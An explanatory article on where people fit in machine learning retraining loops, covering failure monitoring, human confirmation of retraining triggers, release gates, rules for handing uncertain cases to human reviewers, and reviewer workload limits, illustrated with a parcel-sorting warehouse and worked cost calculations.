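# Human roles in machine learning systems that retrain themselves: confirming failures and taking over unresolved cases

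## How a retraining loop works and where people stand in it

In a retraining loop, software repeatedly finds failures in a machine learning model already in use, trains the model on them, tests the new version and puts it into service. Software can now do most of this work, but people usually still confirm that suspected failures are real, approve the new version and take the cases the software cannot settle. Each of these jobs takes time and guards against a different mistake. Which jobs people keep therefore affects both the system's safety and its throughput, the number of failures it repairs in a given time.

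### Why a working model starts to fail

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Engineers collect examples with the correct answers, and training software adjusts the parameters until the model's answers come close to the correct ones. Deployment means using the trained model on real cases. Retraining means running the training again with newer examples.

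Suppose a warehouse has a camera over every conveyor belt. A model reads the delivery postcode from a photograph of each parcel's label, and the belt carries the parcel to the matching loading bay. The model is right 99 times in 100. Then a courier that carries 5% of the parcels redesigns its label, putting the return address where the delivery address used to be. The model now reads the return postcode on half of that courier's parcels, and the belt takes those parcels to the wrong bay.

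The labels have changed while the model's parameters have stayed the same. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes the general problem that a model performs poorly on data very different from its training examples. The software also reports no error, because a return postcode is a valid postcode. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases silent failures, because the system stays available and gives technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

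### From monitoring to a confirmed failure

A round is one pass through the loop, from the signal that starts it to the release or rejection of a new model. Monitoring comes before any round and collects data on what the deployed model receives and produces. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes manual, semi-automated and fully automated monitoring. In manual monitoring, engineers inspect the system periodically or rely on users' feedback. Fully automated monitoring raises alerts without human involvement.

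Somebody at the warehouse has to choose what to measure. If nobody gives it much thought, the monitors will probably cover whatever is easy to count, such as whether the cameras are on and how fast the model answers, and those figures will look fine even when parcels go astray. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software observes, detects and reports, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. There is little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

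A trigger is the signal that starts a round. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, lists five: a person's command, a schedule, the arrival of new training data, a drop in the model's performance, and a marked change in the incoming data. Other systems count failures. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a training toolkit for language-model agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks). The toolkit starts a round automatically when it has stored enough failures, when one cause dominates those failures, when it has enough corrected examples, or when the average score has drifted below its baseline.

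People choose the thresholds, and a poor choice can hide a failure. In the warehouse, misreading half the labels of a courier with 5% of the traffic lowers overall accuracy from 99% to about 96.5%. An alarm set at 95% would not go off, but a separate alarm for each courier would go off the same day. Where a person has to start the retraining round, the fault lasts until someone notices it. Manual starts are still the usual practice in the neighbouring field of programming agents, whose loops do not retrain a model. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 of these loops and found that people started 78% of them by hand.

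In trigger confirmation, a person or another model checks that the failure is real before the round begins. A worker might open fifty of the suspicious photographs and see the new layout, or she might find that the model read every parcel correctly and staff at a distant depot scanned them wrongly. In the second case, without her check, the loop would teach the model wrong answers and the warehouse would pay for a round it did not need. That expense should be weighed against the cost of her time.

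*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) gives an example of how the check might work in an office. A model that predicts which customers will leave gets worse after a promotional campaign. Software traces the change to two measures of customer behaviour and finds that retraining fixed a similar problem before. The engineer on call receives these findings rather than just an alert, reviews the evidence, approves the retraining, and later decides whether to release the retrained model. The example doesn't show how often engineers in that position would decide correctly.

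### From a confirmed failure to a new model

A real failure may not be the model's fault. Attribution means deciding whether it comes from the model, a tool, a rule, the data or the test itself. Parcels in the wrong bay could indicate a dirty lens, a table that assigns a new postcode to the wrong bay, or an outdated answer key. Retraining is not the right fix for any of these. If nobody checks the cause, the model learns to compensate for the dirty lens and may fail again when someone cleans the lens.

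*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024) criticises existing adaptation methods for ignoring why a model has declined, and proposes that the system diagnose the cause before choosing a remedy. Google Cloud's pipeline uses a cruder version of this idea. If incoming data lack expected fields or contain unexpected ones, the pipeline should stop so that people can investigate. If the fields are correct but their statistical pattern has changed, it should retrain. *AgentTune* has a language model choose among five causes: wrong tool, wrong routing, incomplete reasoning, invented output, or getting stuck in a loop. All five appear to be faults in the agent's own conduct. None seems to cover a broken tool, which is where a second check by a person would be most useful.

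To build the training data, the loop next needs photographs of the new label paired with the right postcodes. The source of those postcodes matters more than the number of photographs. If the loop treats the model's own readings as correct, it will train the model to read return addresses with greater confidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, calls this a self-confirming loop. In such a loop, the same model produces the answers and judges them, so its mistakes and its judgements share a bias, and training strengthens the errors it makes with the most confidence.

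The warehouse has better sources in the courier's delivery records and in workers who can read the photographs, but workers misread things too. In crowd agreement, one of the ten design patterns in Andersen and Maalej's catalogue, several people answer the same case independently, and a fixed rule settles their conflicts.

People have the least to do in the training step, though someone must decide how many old photographs to mix with the new ones. With too few old photographs, the model may learn the new layout but get worse at handling the others. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a regression.

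### Testing and release

The release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the current one. Google Cloud's version compares the two models on the whole test set and on separate segments of the data, because the average can improve while results get worse for one group of customers. People have to keep the test set up to date. Last year's test set has no photographs of the redesigned label, so it tests only whether the new model can still read the old labels.

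They also have to decide which regressions they will tolerate, and a loop that checks only reported failures can miss them. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an example from credit checking, where software proposes edits to the programs around a language model but not to the model itself. One edit removed 287 false alarms and introduced only 4 new ones, but it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong by clearing cases that should have been flagged. The gate rejected the edit, which a test that counted only false alarms would have passed.

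After the tests, a person can approve the release, refuse it, or allow it on a small scale. In Google Cloud's pipeline, the new model goes through a limited trial on live traffic or a side-by-side comparison with the old model before replacing it. The pipeline also records the previous version so that engineers can go back to it. A warehouse that skipped all these steps would change the model on every belt at once and would learn of a regression only from staff at the loading bays.

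### Cases the loop cannot settle

An unresolved case is either a suspected failure that the loop cannot confirm or a confirmed failure that it cannot repair. What a person can usefully do depends on which kind it is.

The loop should make a handover, that is, pass a case to a person, when nobody can establish the right answer or when the model's input doesn't contain it. For example, if a parcel turns up at the wrong depot with a torn label and the warehouse has already deleted the photograph, nobody can tell whether the model misread the label, so putting the case into the training data would be guesswork. If a redesigned label prints the postcode too small for the cameras to resolve, the right answer is in the courier's records, but retraining won't enable the model to read it from the photograph.

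The obvious remedy for the small print is to fix another component, either by fitting a sharper camera or by having the belt software take the postcode from the courier's electronic records. Naveed and colleagues count fixes to data, settings and code among the ordinary responses to a production fault, along with retraining and returning to an earlier version.

If the loop failed because it had too few good examples, people can create new ones. Andersen and Maalej call this pattern "trick the model". People construct or alter inputs, looking especially for those the model gets wrong with high confidence, and then supply training examples to correct these errors. Warehouse staff, for example, could print mock labels with the return address in a dozen positions. This does not help with unconfirmed cases or with digits the camera cannot see.

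People can also handle the case by hand. A pattern that Andersen and Maalej call active moderation estimates how sure the model is of each prediction and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. They concede that it cannot catch all misbehaviour and that near-perfect accuracy takes a great deal of manual work. For example, the return address is crisp and legible, so the model may well read it with full confidence, and the parcel would then never reach a human sorter. A broader rule that sends every parcel from that courier to a staffed belt would catch it.

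Such a rule is close to another response on Naveed and colleagues' list, restricting where the system is used. A restriction doesn't require proof that the model is to blame, so the warehouse can take the courier off the automatic belts while it is still investigating.

The remaining choice is to accept the failure. If three parcels a week go wrong and the depot forwards them cheaply, a repair may cost more than it saves and could cause new regressions. But somebody should make that decision and write it down. Otherwise the same three parcels may set off the trigger every week, or the number may climb to three hundred while everyone assumes a colleague accepted it.

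### Three arrangements of people and software

Researchers use "human in the loop" in different senses. Andersen and Maalej use it for any system that learns from the feedback of users or experts. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve it for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people correct it. They propose "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides with the machine's help. By their definition, a factory's automatic defect detector whose findings inspectors confirm has a human in the loop, while a manager who orders stock using software's estimates has an AI in the loop.

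Chen and colleagues ask something narrower, which suits retraining better: who validates an improvement? With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, software generates the signal that says whether a change is good, while people audit the results and control release. In a closed loop the system produces, checks and applies its own changes without human review. (Papers on automated driving also use "closed loop" for a simulation in which the model's actions change the scene.)

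The survey classifies nearly all the work it covers as human on the loop. This is good evidence of what researchers study but much weaker evidence of how the average company runs its models, because the survey counts papers rather than deployments and covers the practice of the leading AI companies only as far as they publish it. The classification was also largely automatic, with a single annotator checking and correcting it.

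Keeping a human in the loop is most worthwhile when changes are rare, mistakes are serious, and no automatic test is very reliable. A courier might redesign its labels once a year, and spending an hour checking the new examples and the retrained model's errors is much less trouble than dealing with a day of misrouted parcels. The reviewer may also notice that the test measures the wrong thing, which its score can't show.

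A human on the loop makes sense once there are more changes than people can read. Software does the repetitive checking, and people focus on audits and the release. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) place a customer-service system in this category. Chen and colleagues also point to the history of research on models that revise their own answers, which moved from unaided self-criticism towards outside checks such as running the code. They judge that this reduction in autonomy made the methods more reliable.

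The argument for a closed loop is speed, and it applies where the automatic check is hard to fool. The survey reports an experiment in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restarted progress. This suggests that the models lacked outside evidence, which a depot's delivery record could supply as well as a person could. The survey's best example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole later stage of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model, over four rounds and several weeks, with nobody in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry had 0.87. Midway, it detected that its internal measure of progress no longer matched the outside score, and it changed its search in response. People had still set its objective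 and the range of changes it could try.

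## When it pays to have a person confirm a trigger

Having a person confirm each trigger prevents needless retraining rounds, but it takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may mistakenly dismiss a real failure. Whether the check is worthwhile depends mostly on how many of the alerts are false and how much harm a missed failure does.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose the warehouse handles 200 types of label and a monitor checks each type once a week. In a typical week, the model has begun to fail on four of them. The monitor catches 90% of real failures, which produces an average of 3.6 correct alerts a week. It also flags 5% of the 196 types that are fine, which adds 9.8 false alerts. Only 27% of the 13.4 alerts are correct.

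The monitor sounds accurate but performs poorly here because only 2% of label types fail in a given week. This proportion is the base rate. Healthy types outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them is enough to produce most of the alerts. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) explains that people tend to overlook the base rate and assume that an alarm from an accurate system is probably right. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, restates Stefan Axelsson's 2000 lesson for computer security that useful detection needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate.

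Now add a reviewer who accepts 95% of real alerts and rejects 90% of false ones. Each week 3.42 real alerts and 0.98 false ones get through, so 78% of the rounds now address a real failure. In exchange, the warehouse loses 0.18 real failures a week, or about one every five or six weeks, that the monitor had caught. The reviewer also can't recover the 0.4 failures a week that the monitor missed, because nobody receives an alert about them. (The reviewer's percentages are invented. A company would have to measure its own.)

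A better monitor would prevent some of the false alarms that a reviewer would catch. If it wrongly flagged 1% of healthy types rather than 5%, 65% of its alerts would be real even without a reviewer. But a monitor that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on data that had not changed. One popular measure, the population stability index, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, but on fewer than two days when it held 200. Another detector raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly every change Singh introduced. The test used a single dataset. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds cut false alarms substantially, but the counts in the appendix are the same with and without them.

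### What a check has to save

The reviewer is worth having if the needless rounds she prevents cost more than the harm and expense she adds. For a single alert, compared with starting a round at once, the warehouse should confirm if

q·s·F > (1 − q)(m·M + D) + r

where

- q is the share of alerts that are false, and s the share of these that the reviewer rejects;
- F is the cost of a needless round;
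- m is the share of real failures that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and M the cost of missing one;
- D is the cost of delaying the repair of a real failure while she checks;
- r is the cost of the review itself.

The left side is the expected saving. The right side includes the reviewer's time, which every alert takes up, and the losses from delay and wrong rejection, which occur only if the failure is real.

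Let one review cost 1 unit, a needless round 10, a delay 5 and a missed failure 100. With 73% of alerts false, the saving is 0.73 × 0.9 × 10, or 6.6. The cost is 0.27 × (0.05 × 100 + 5) + 1, or 3.7, so confirmation pays. If a missed failure costs 500, the right side rises to 9.1 and confirmation does not pay. Over a week's 13.4 alerts the costs are:

| Weekly cost | Start a round on every alert | Confirm first, missed failure costs 100 | Confirm first, missed failure costs 500 |
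|---|---|---|---|
| Needless rounds | 98 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Reviews | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Delay | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Real failures rejected | 0 | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 98 | 59.2 | 131.2 |

With the other figures unchanged, confirmation stops being worthwhile once a missed failure costs more than about 316. If a missed failure still costs 100, confirmation stops being worthwhile once a needless retraining round costs less than about 5.6. A warehouse that can retrain overnight on idle computers may well be below that figure.

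*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with an automatic check. The system retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, enough correct answers have arrived, and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise it raises an alert and keeps the current model. Over 30 runs on one data stream with a planted change, it retrained 60 times before the change, while a policy that retrained on every detection did so 510 times. Some of those early retrainings may have been responses to real changes already in the data. But when the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, policies that retrained freely scored at least as well on all 13 streams. The cautious system clearly beat all three alternatives (retraining on detection, retraining on a schedule and never retraining) on just four streams, and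 only when the penalty for each retraining equalled that of at least 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. When the penalty was very high, never retraining scored best.

The base rate of failures matters as much as the prices. Suppose several couriers redesign their labels before Christmas and 40 types fail in one week. Then only 18% of the alerts are false, and checking each one costs far more than it saves. Human confirmation that is valuable in a quiet month should therefore be skipped in a busy one. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) similarly recommends setting automatic triggers on the assumption that change is more likely around events such as product launches, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

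This assumes that, without a reviewer, the warehouse would retrain on every alert, but it could also ignore them all. The standard rule for that choice, given in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), is to retrain if the probability that the model is out of date exceeds the cost of needless retraining divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of waiting. For the warehouse, this threshold is 10/110, or 9%, and 27% of its alerts are real, so it should retrain. If a missed failure cost less than about 27, ignoring every alert would be cheaper than retraining on every alert, and a reviewer would be worthwhile only if using one cost even less than ignoring them.

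### When a missed failure is expensive

The more serious a failure is, the weaker the case for having a person confirm it before the repair starts, because a reviewer who wrongly stops a repair does the most damage where the repair matters most. If the parcels contain medicines, the warehouse should start the retraining round immediately and have people examine the new model at the release gate. A needless round can still end there without changing anything on the belts.

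Another option is to protect the parcels first, by taking the courier off the automatic belts, and confirm afterwards. This removes most of the cost of delay, but that alone doesn't make confirmation worthwhile. If a missed failure costs 500, confirmation costs 7.7 and saves 6.6 even with no cost of delay, because the reviewer still rejects one real failure in twenty and sends the courier back to the belts.

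So the protection has to stay until there is better evidence than her opinion, such as a day of delivery records. If the staffed belt adds 2 units per alert and the records cut wrong rejections to 1%, the cost falls to 4.3 and confirmation is worthwhile again. Most of these precautions will follow false alerts, so they need to cost little and be easy to undo, which rules out stopping every belt in the building.

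The warehouse could also require two people, working separately, to reject an alert before dropping it. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both reject only one in 400 real failures, while still removing 81% of false alerts. Even if every alert gets two reviews, the reviews cost 3.7 and save 5.9.

Going back to the previous model, the best-known protective action in software, helps only if the newest model caused the trouble. It doesn't help with a redesigned label, for example, because both models misread it. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues tested goes back to the old model if the inputs become corrupt while a new one is on trial, and it blocks retraining until 200 clean cases have arrived in a row. On a stream with subtle corruption, its filter recognised only 0.5% of the bad records. The later trials did trigger returns to the old model, but with each retraining counted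 as equal to one wrong prediction, the system's net score was still about 8% below that of simply retraining on every detection, partly because its cautious rules left it fewer examples to train on.

### Scheduled, performance-based and drift-based triggers

What a reviewer has to confirm depends on the trigger. With a scheduled trigger, there is no alleged failure to check. A performance-based trigger needs correct answers, which the warehouse gets only after parcels have reached their depots. It can be mistaken if the sample was small or the answers were wrong, so the reviewer should look at the answers.

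A drift-based trigger uses a statistical test to detect changes in the data. If the test checks only the incoming photographs, it can react before any delivery records arrive, but it will also react when a courier repaints its logo. A reviewer can help by judging whether the change hurts the model's readings. Even if it does, retraining may not fix the problem; *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about drift detectors in general.

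In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a schedule, an error threshold and a drift test as triggers for retraining, using 3,933 simulated runs that each allowed a limited number of retraining rounds. The drift test checked for changes in the model's errors rather than its inputs. For models that did not learn between rounds, the schedule did best after a sudden change in artificial data, with 70% accuracy against 62% for the error threshold and 61% for the drift test. The error threshold had used 66–77% of its rounds in response to noise before the change came. The drift test triggered retraining too rarely, using only 30% of its rounds when change was gradual. The reactive triggers did better than the schedule only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that difference was not statistically significant.

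An odd result in Dasari's study supports having a person confirm triggers. When each retraining round took longer, and no other could start until it finished, the error threshold's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%. The slow pipeline had blocked many of the false triggers, which left some rounds for the real change. A reviewer who rejected false alerts would presumably do the same, and more selectively. The result also means that where rounds are limited, any estimate of the harm from a needless round should include the loss of the useful round it displaces.

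These results don't settle which trigger is best. Dasari used a simple linear model that received the correct answers immediately. When the model also learned a little from every case, no trigger did meaningfully better than never retraining. Katz reached nearly the opposite conclusion about schedules. In his simulation, a trigger that compared the deployed model with a shadow copy that kept learning beat the best schedule in all 72 scenarios that included a change, at about two-thirds of the cost on average. But Katz set the trigger's threshold using simulated histories like those in the test, which a company facing a new kind of failure can't do.

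Results from less artificial data are mixed too. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts of computing demand, retraining only when drift was detected took half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule and improved accuracy for half of the time series. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that an over-sensitive detector used more energy than periodic retraining. Tuning seems to matter at least as much as the type of trigger.

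An easy substitute for a human check is to wait and see whether the signal lasts. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested a trigger that had to stay above its threshold for three consecutive batches of flight data. It updated the model slightly more often than a fixed schedule did and gave a slightly worse result, but the model was barely better than guessing under every policy, so the comparison is weak evidence. Waiting can filter out a chance fluctuation but not a lasting fault such as a dirty lens.

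### Formal models of when to retrain

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, try to calculate the best time to retrain by minimising the sum of the retraining cost and the staleness cost, which is the harm from keeping an old model. They estimate the staleness cost from the old model's errors on recent labelled data, giving more weight to errors on cases that resemble current user queries. They then subtract the result of the same calculation on the model's training data, so that only the deterioration counts. In their example, a firm that values mansions need not retrain its model just because the prices of studio flats have changed.

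The CARA method sets its retraining rule using past data. It can retrain when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, when the accumulated cost does, or at the interval that would have cost least on the past data. On electricity data, the threshold on current staleness cost 8% more than the best possible schedule in hindsight. Two standard drift detectors cost 157% and 286% more, because they retrained about 12 and 20 times, while CARA retrained between two and three times. The savings came partly from accepting a less accurate model. Averaged over the prices tested, CARA was 68% accurate on these data, compared with 72–73% for the detectors.

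Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes nearly stable data and a task of constant difficulty. They minimise α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period), where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method uses as few as seven earlier models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of future ones. It retrains if doing so lowers a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, its predicted 95th percentile.

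They also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over T periods, the best plan never includes more than T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. For ten weekly periods, with an α of 0.9 and an L of 0.01 (one percentage point), the limit is 10 − √90, or about 0.5, so the best plan is not to retrain.

The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh. On the electricity data, the method retrained 0.1 times on average when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low. The best numbers in hindsight were 0 and 5.6, so the method adjusted in the right direction but still retrained too rarely when the cost was low. The drift detectors retrained equally often at both costs.

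Neither model includes human review as a choice. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis allow only "retrain" or "keep". Regol and colleagues count experts' time as part of the cost of retraining, which would misstate the cost of confirmation because a reviewer also spends time on the alerts she rejects. In the warehouse, the reviewer carries out about three reviews for every round that goes ahead. Sadeghian and colleagues come closer, since they add 5% of the cost of a retraining for each alert to cover review time, but nobody in their simulation reads the alerts or makes a decision.

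### What the confirmation rule assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's. The 90% and 95% must describe her accuracy on the alerts that this monitor raises, which are not a random sample of labels. A smudged photograph may lead both the monitor and the reviewer to report a false failure. If she rejects only half of the false alerts rather than 90%, the saving drops from 6.6 to just under 3.7 and the whole benefit disappears. The case for a second reviewer depends even more on independence, because two people who look at the same smudged photograph may make the same mistake. Delivery records are a better check because they do not come from the photograph.

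None of the retraining studies described above includes a human reviewer, so they do not measure how far such errors overlap. A warehouse could measure this by adding alerts whose correct answers are known to the reviewer's work and counting her mistakes on each kind of alert.

The rule also treats M as fixed. If the monitor flags the same label again next week and the reviewer judges it afresh, a wrong rejection means one more week of misrouted parcels. If she dismisses it again because she remembers dismissing it before, the misrouting could continue for months. Similarly, F is lower when one round can deal with several alerts, because adding a label type to a round that is already going ahead costs little.

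Finally, the rule assumes that the reviewer has time for every review. At 13 alerts a week, she probably does. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day stopped using them and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

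## Which cases to hand to people, and how many they can take

Handing a case to a person is worthwhile only if they are likely to do better than the model and have time to look at it. The classic handover rule assumes both. Researchers have since dropped each assumption, and the assumption about time matters more as a retraining loop speeds up.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's 1970 rule compares the cost of a review with the expected cost of accepting the model's answer. Suppose having a person read a parcel label costs 2 units and sending the parcel to the wrong bay costs 20. If the model assigns its reading a 95% probability of being correct, accepting it costs 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, less than the review. If the probability is only 80%, accepting it costs 4 units on average, so the warehouse should hand the case to a person.

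Let c be the cost of handover as a fraction of the cost of an error. The rule is to hand over a case when the model's confidence in its best answer is below 1 − c. Here c is 2/20, so the threshold is 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters, so confidences of 91% and 99% lead to the same decision. The cost can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If misrouting a parcel of medicine costs 200, the threshold for that parcel is 0.99.

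All this depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule does poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. For example, the model may misread the redesigned label with full confidence. Retraining can also change what a given level of confidence means, so the warehouse should compare confidence with actual accuracy again at each release gate.

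### When the person can be wrong too

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to each handover, which in effect assumes that the person always gets the answer right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called their approach learning to defer. They train a model both to make predictions and to select which cases to pass on, penalising the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case. Their example is a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction even when it is uncertain.

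*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the most accurate system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. The paper also allows for a penalty, c, for asking the person. The system then hands over a case when p ≤ h − c, where p is the model's chance of being right on that case and h is the person's.

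Suppose a sorter reads clean labels correctly 95% of the time. The threshold for those labels falls from 0.9 to 0.85. If she reads only 70% of smudged labels correctly, the threshold for those is 0.6, so a smudged label that the model reads with 65% confidence should stay with the model. Chow's rule would send it to her, at a cost of 2, for very little gain in accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the handover rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the person handles poorly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues object that such a model will perform worst on the cases it usually passes to people (*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024). If two sorters are off sick, the model has to decide those cases itself. This seems a good reason to train the model and the rule separately, as Alves and colleagues do, at least where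 staffing varies.

### Limits on each person's workload

None of these rules limits how many cases a person receives. If one sorter is better than the model and all her colleagues at every kind of label, the rules send her every parcel. Alves and colleagues therefore limit how many cases each expert receives in a batch, such as a day's work, and have software search for the best assignment within those limits. The limits can change daily without retraining.

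They tested this on synthetic bank-account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios it was significantly better than an existing method that sends each case to the most suitable analyst who still has room. In the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. They also warn that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse than her colleagues in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also give a retraining loop less lopsided data.

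A limit on reviews can push the threshold below the break-even point. Suppose 60 labels a day fall below 0.9 but the sorters can take only 25, and the 25 most doubtful are those below 0.7. The warehouse then leaves the model to decide some labels with an expected loss of up to 0.3 × 20, or 6, when a review would cost 2. If the sorters are reliable, one more review a day would save about 4 units, which can help the warehouse decide whether to hire.

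People also get less accurate as the day goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts handovers to the expert's recent record, but that record covers only the cases it has handed over, so it may be slow to adjust when the expert's accuracy recovers after lunch.

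In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a person's accuracy rises briefly and then falls as she takes more cases, and they set upper and lower limits on how many she is given. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Both groups report better results than methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant, but their experts were simulated. Their work does establish that a workload limit should reflect how many cases a person can judge well, which may be fewer than she can finish.

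### People as a queue

Cases pile up even when the daily total is within the limit, because they arrive unevenly. In the simplest queue model, a single team reviews cases, cases arrive independently at random, and review times vary randomly around an average. The mean time from handover to decision, in days, is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), where both are in cases per day.

| Situation | Cases arriving per day | Capacity per day | Share of time busy | Mean time per case |
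|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some slack | 20 | 25 | 80% | 0.2 days |
| Almost full | 24 | 25 | 96% | 1 day |
| Fewer but harder cases | 12 | 13 | 92% | 1 day |

From the first row to the second, arrivals rise by a fifth and the time becomes five times as long. The team needs idle time to catch up after a busy morning, and its idle time has fallen from 20% to 4%.

The third row shows what a successful retraining loop might produce. The loop has learned to repair the easy failures, so only 12 cases a day reach the team rather than 20. The remaining cases are torn labels and disputed deliveries, and each takes about 37 minutes of work instead of 19, based on an eight-hour day. Each case therefore takes five times as long to settle as in the first row, even though the number of handovers has fallen by 40%.

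Harder cases probably also vary more in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that takes this into account:

waiting time = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, s is the mean review time, and v is the variance of the review times divided by s². The result is the wait before a review begins, and adding s gives the total time. The table assumes that v is 1. If a few very long cases raise v to 5, the wait triples, and the total in the third row rises from 1 day to about 2.8 days.

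In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI help it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of the results contain an error that the reviewer misses, and these come back as extra work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary much more. Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, people wait longer with the AI than without it. Above that rate, the time saved outweighs the added variation and the queue is shorter with the AI. The lower average therefore helps most when a team is already near capacity. Capacity here means the time of the people who can judge the cases, often a few senior staff, rather than the size of the department.

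A fixed threshold for sending cases to people will be wrong much of the time, because the queue varies. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem for social media posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected benefit exceeds the delay it would cause to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion, although they assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

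The best policy for an overloaded reviewer can still leave risky work unchecked. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their model, the reviewer's best policy changed from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than a 33% chance. The model accounts for the harm from missed errors, but she has too many drafts to check them all. A warehouse that finds the 33% threshold unacceptable has to add review capacity or slow the arrival of cases.

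### The ceiling on a loop's speed

Suppose a retraining round takes 10 days, of which 2 are human work. If the company makes everything else ten times faster, the other 8 days become 0.8 and the round takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the round would still take 2 days, so automating the rest can make it at most 5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

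The ceiling may be lower in practice, because faster rounds take up more of the same people's time. If rounds run back to back, a reviewer who works 2 days on each one spends 20% of her time on them when they last 10 days and 71% when they last 2.8 days, so any other duties compete with the loop. If the remaining failures also take her nearly twice as long, as in the table, her 2 days become about 3.8, and the tenfold improvement elsewhere makes the whole loop only about 2.2 times as fast.

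Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats human review as one possible limit on a much larger loop, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. His model asks whether a small improvement leads to further improvements that grow or die out. The test is whether R = χa/σ is greater than 1, where

- a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research;
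- χ is the share of that gain that survives evaluation, integration and deployment;
- σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

Burtsev gives human review no separate variable but lists it with experimental capacity and secure computing as a bottleneck that can reduce χ as the workload grows. For example, if a/σ is 2 and χ is 0.75, R is 1.5 and improvements build on each other. If a backlog of reviews cuts χ to 0.45, R falls to 0.9 and improvements fade. χ can be high with a lot of human work if the reviews are efficient, and low in a fully automatic system whose results fail their tests, so it does not measure how few people are involved.

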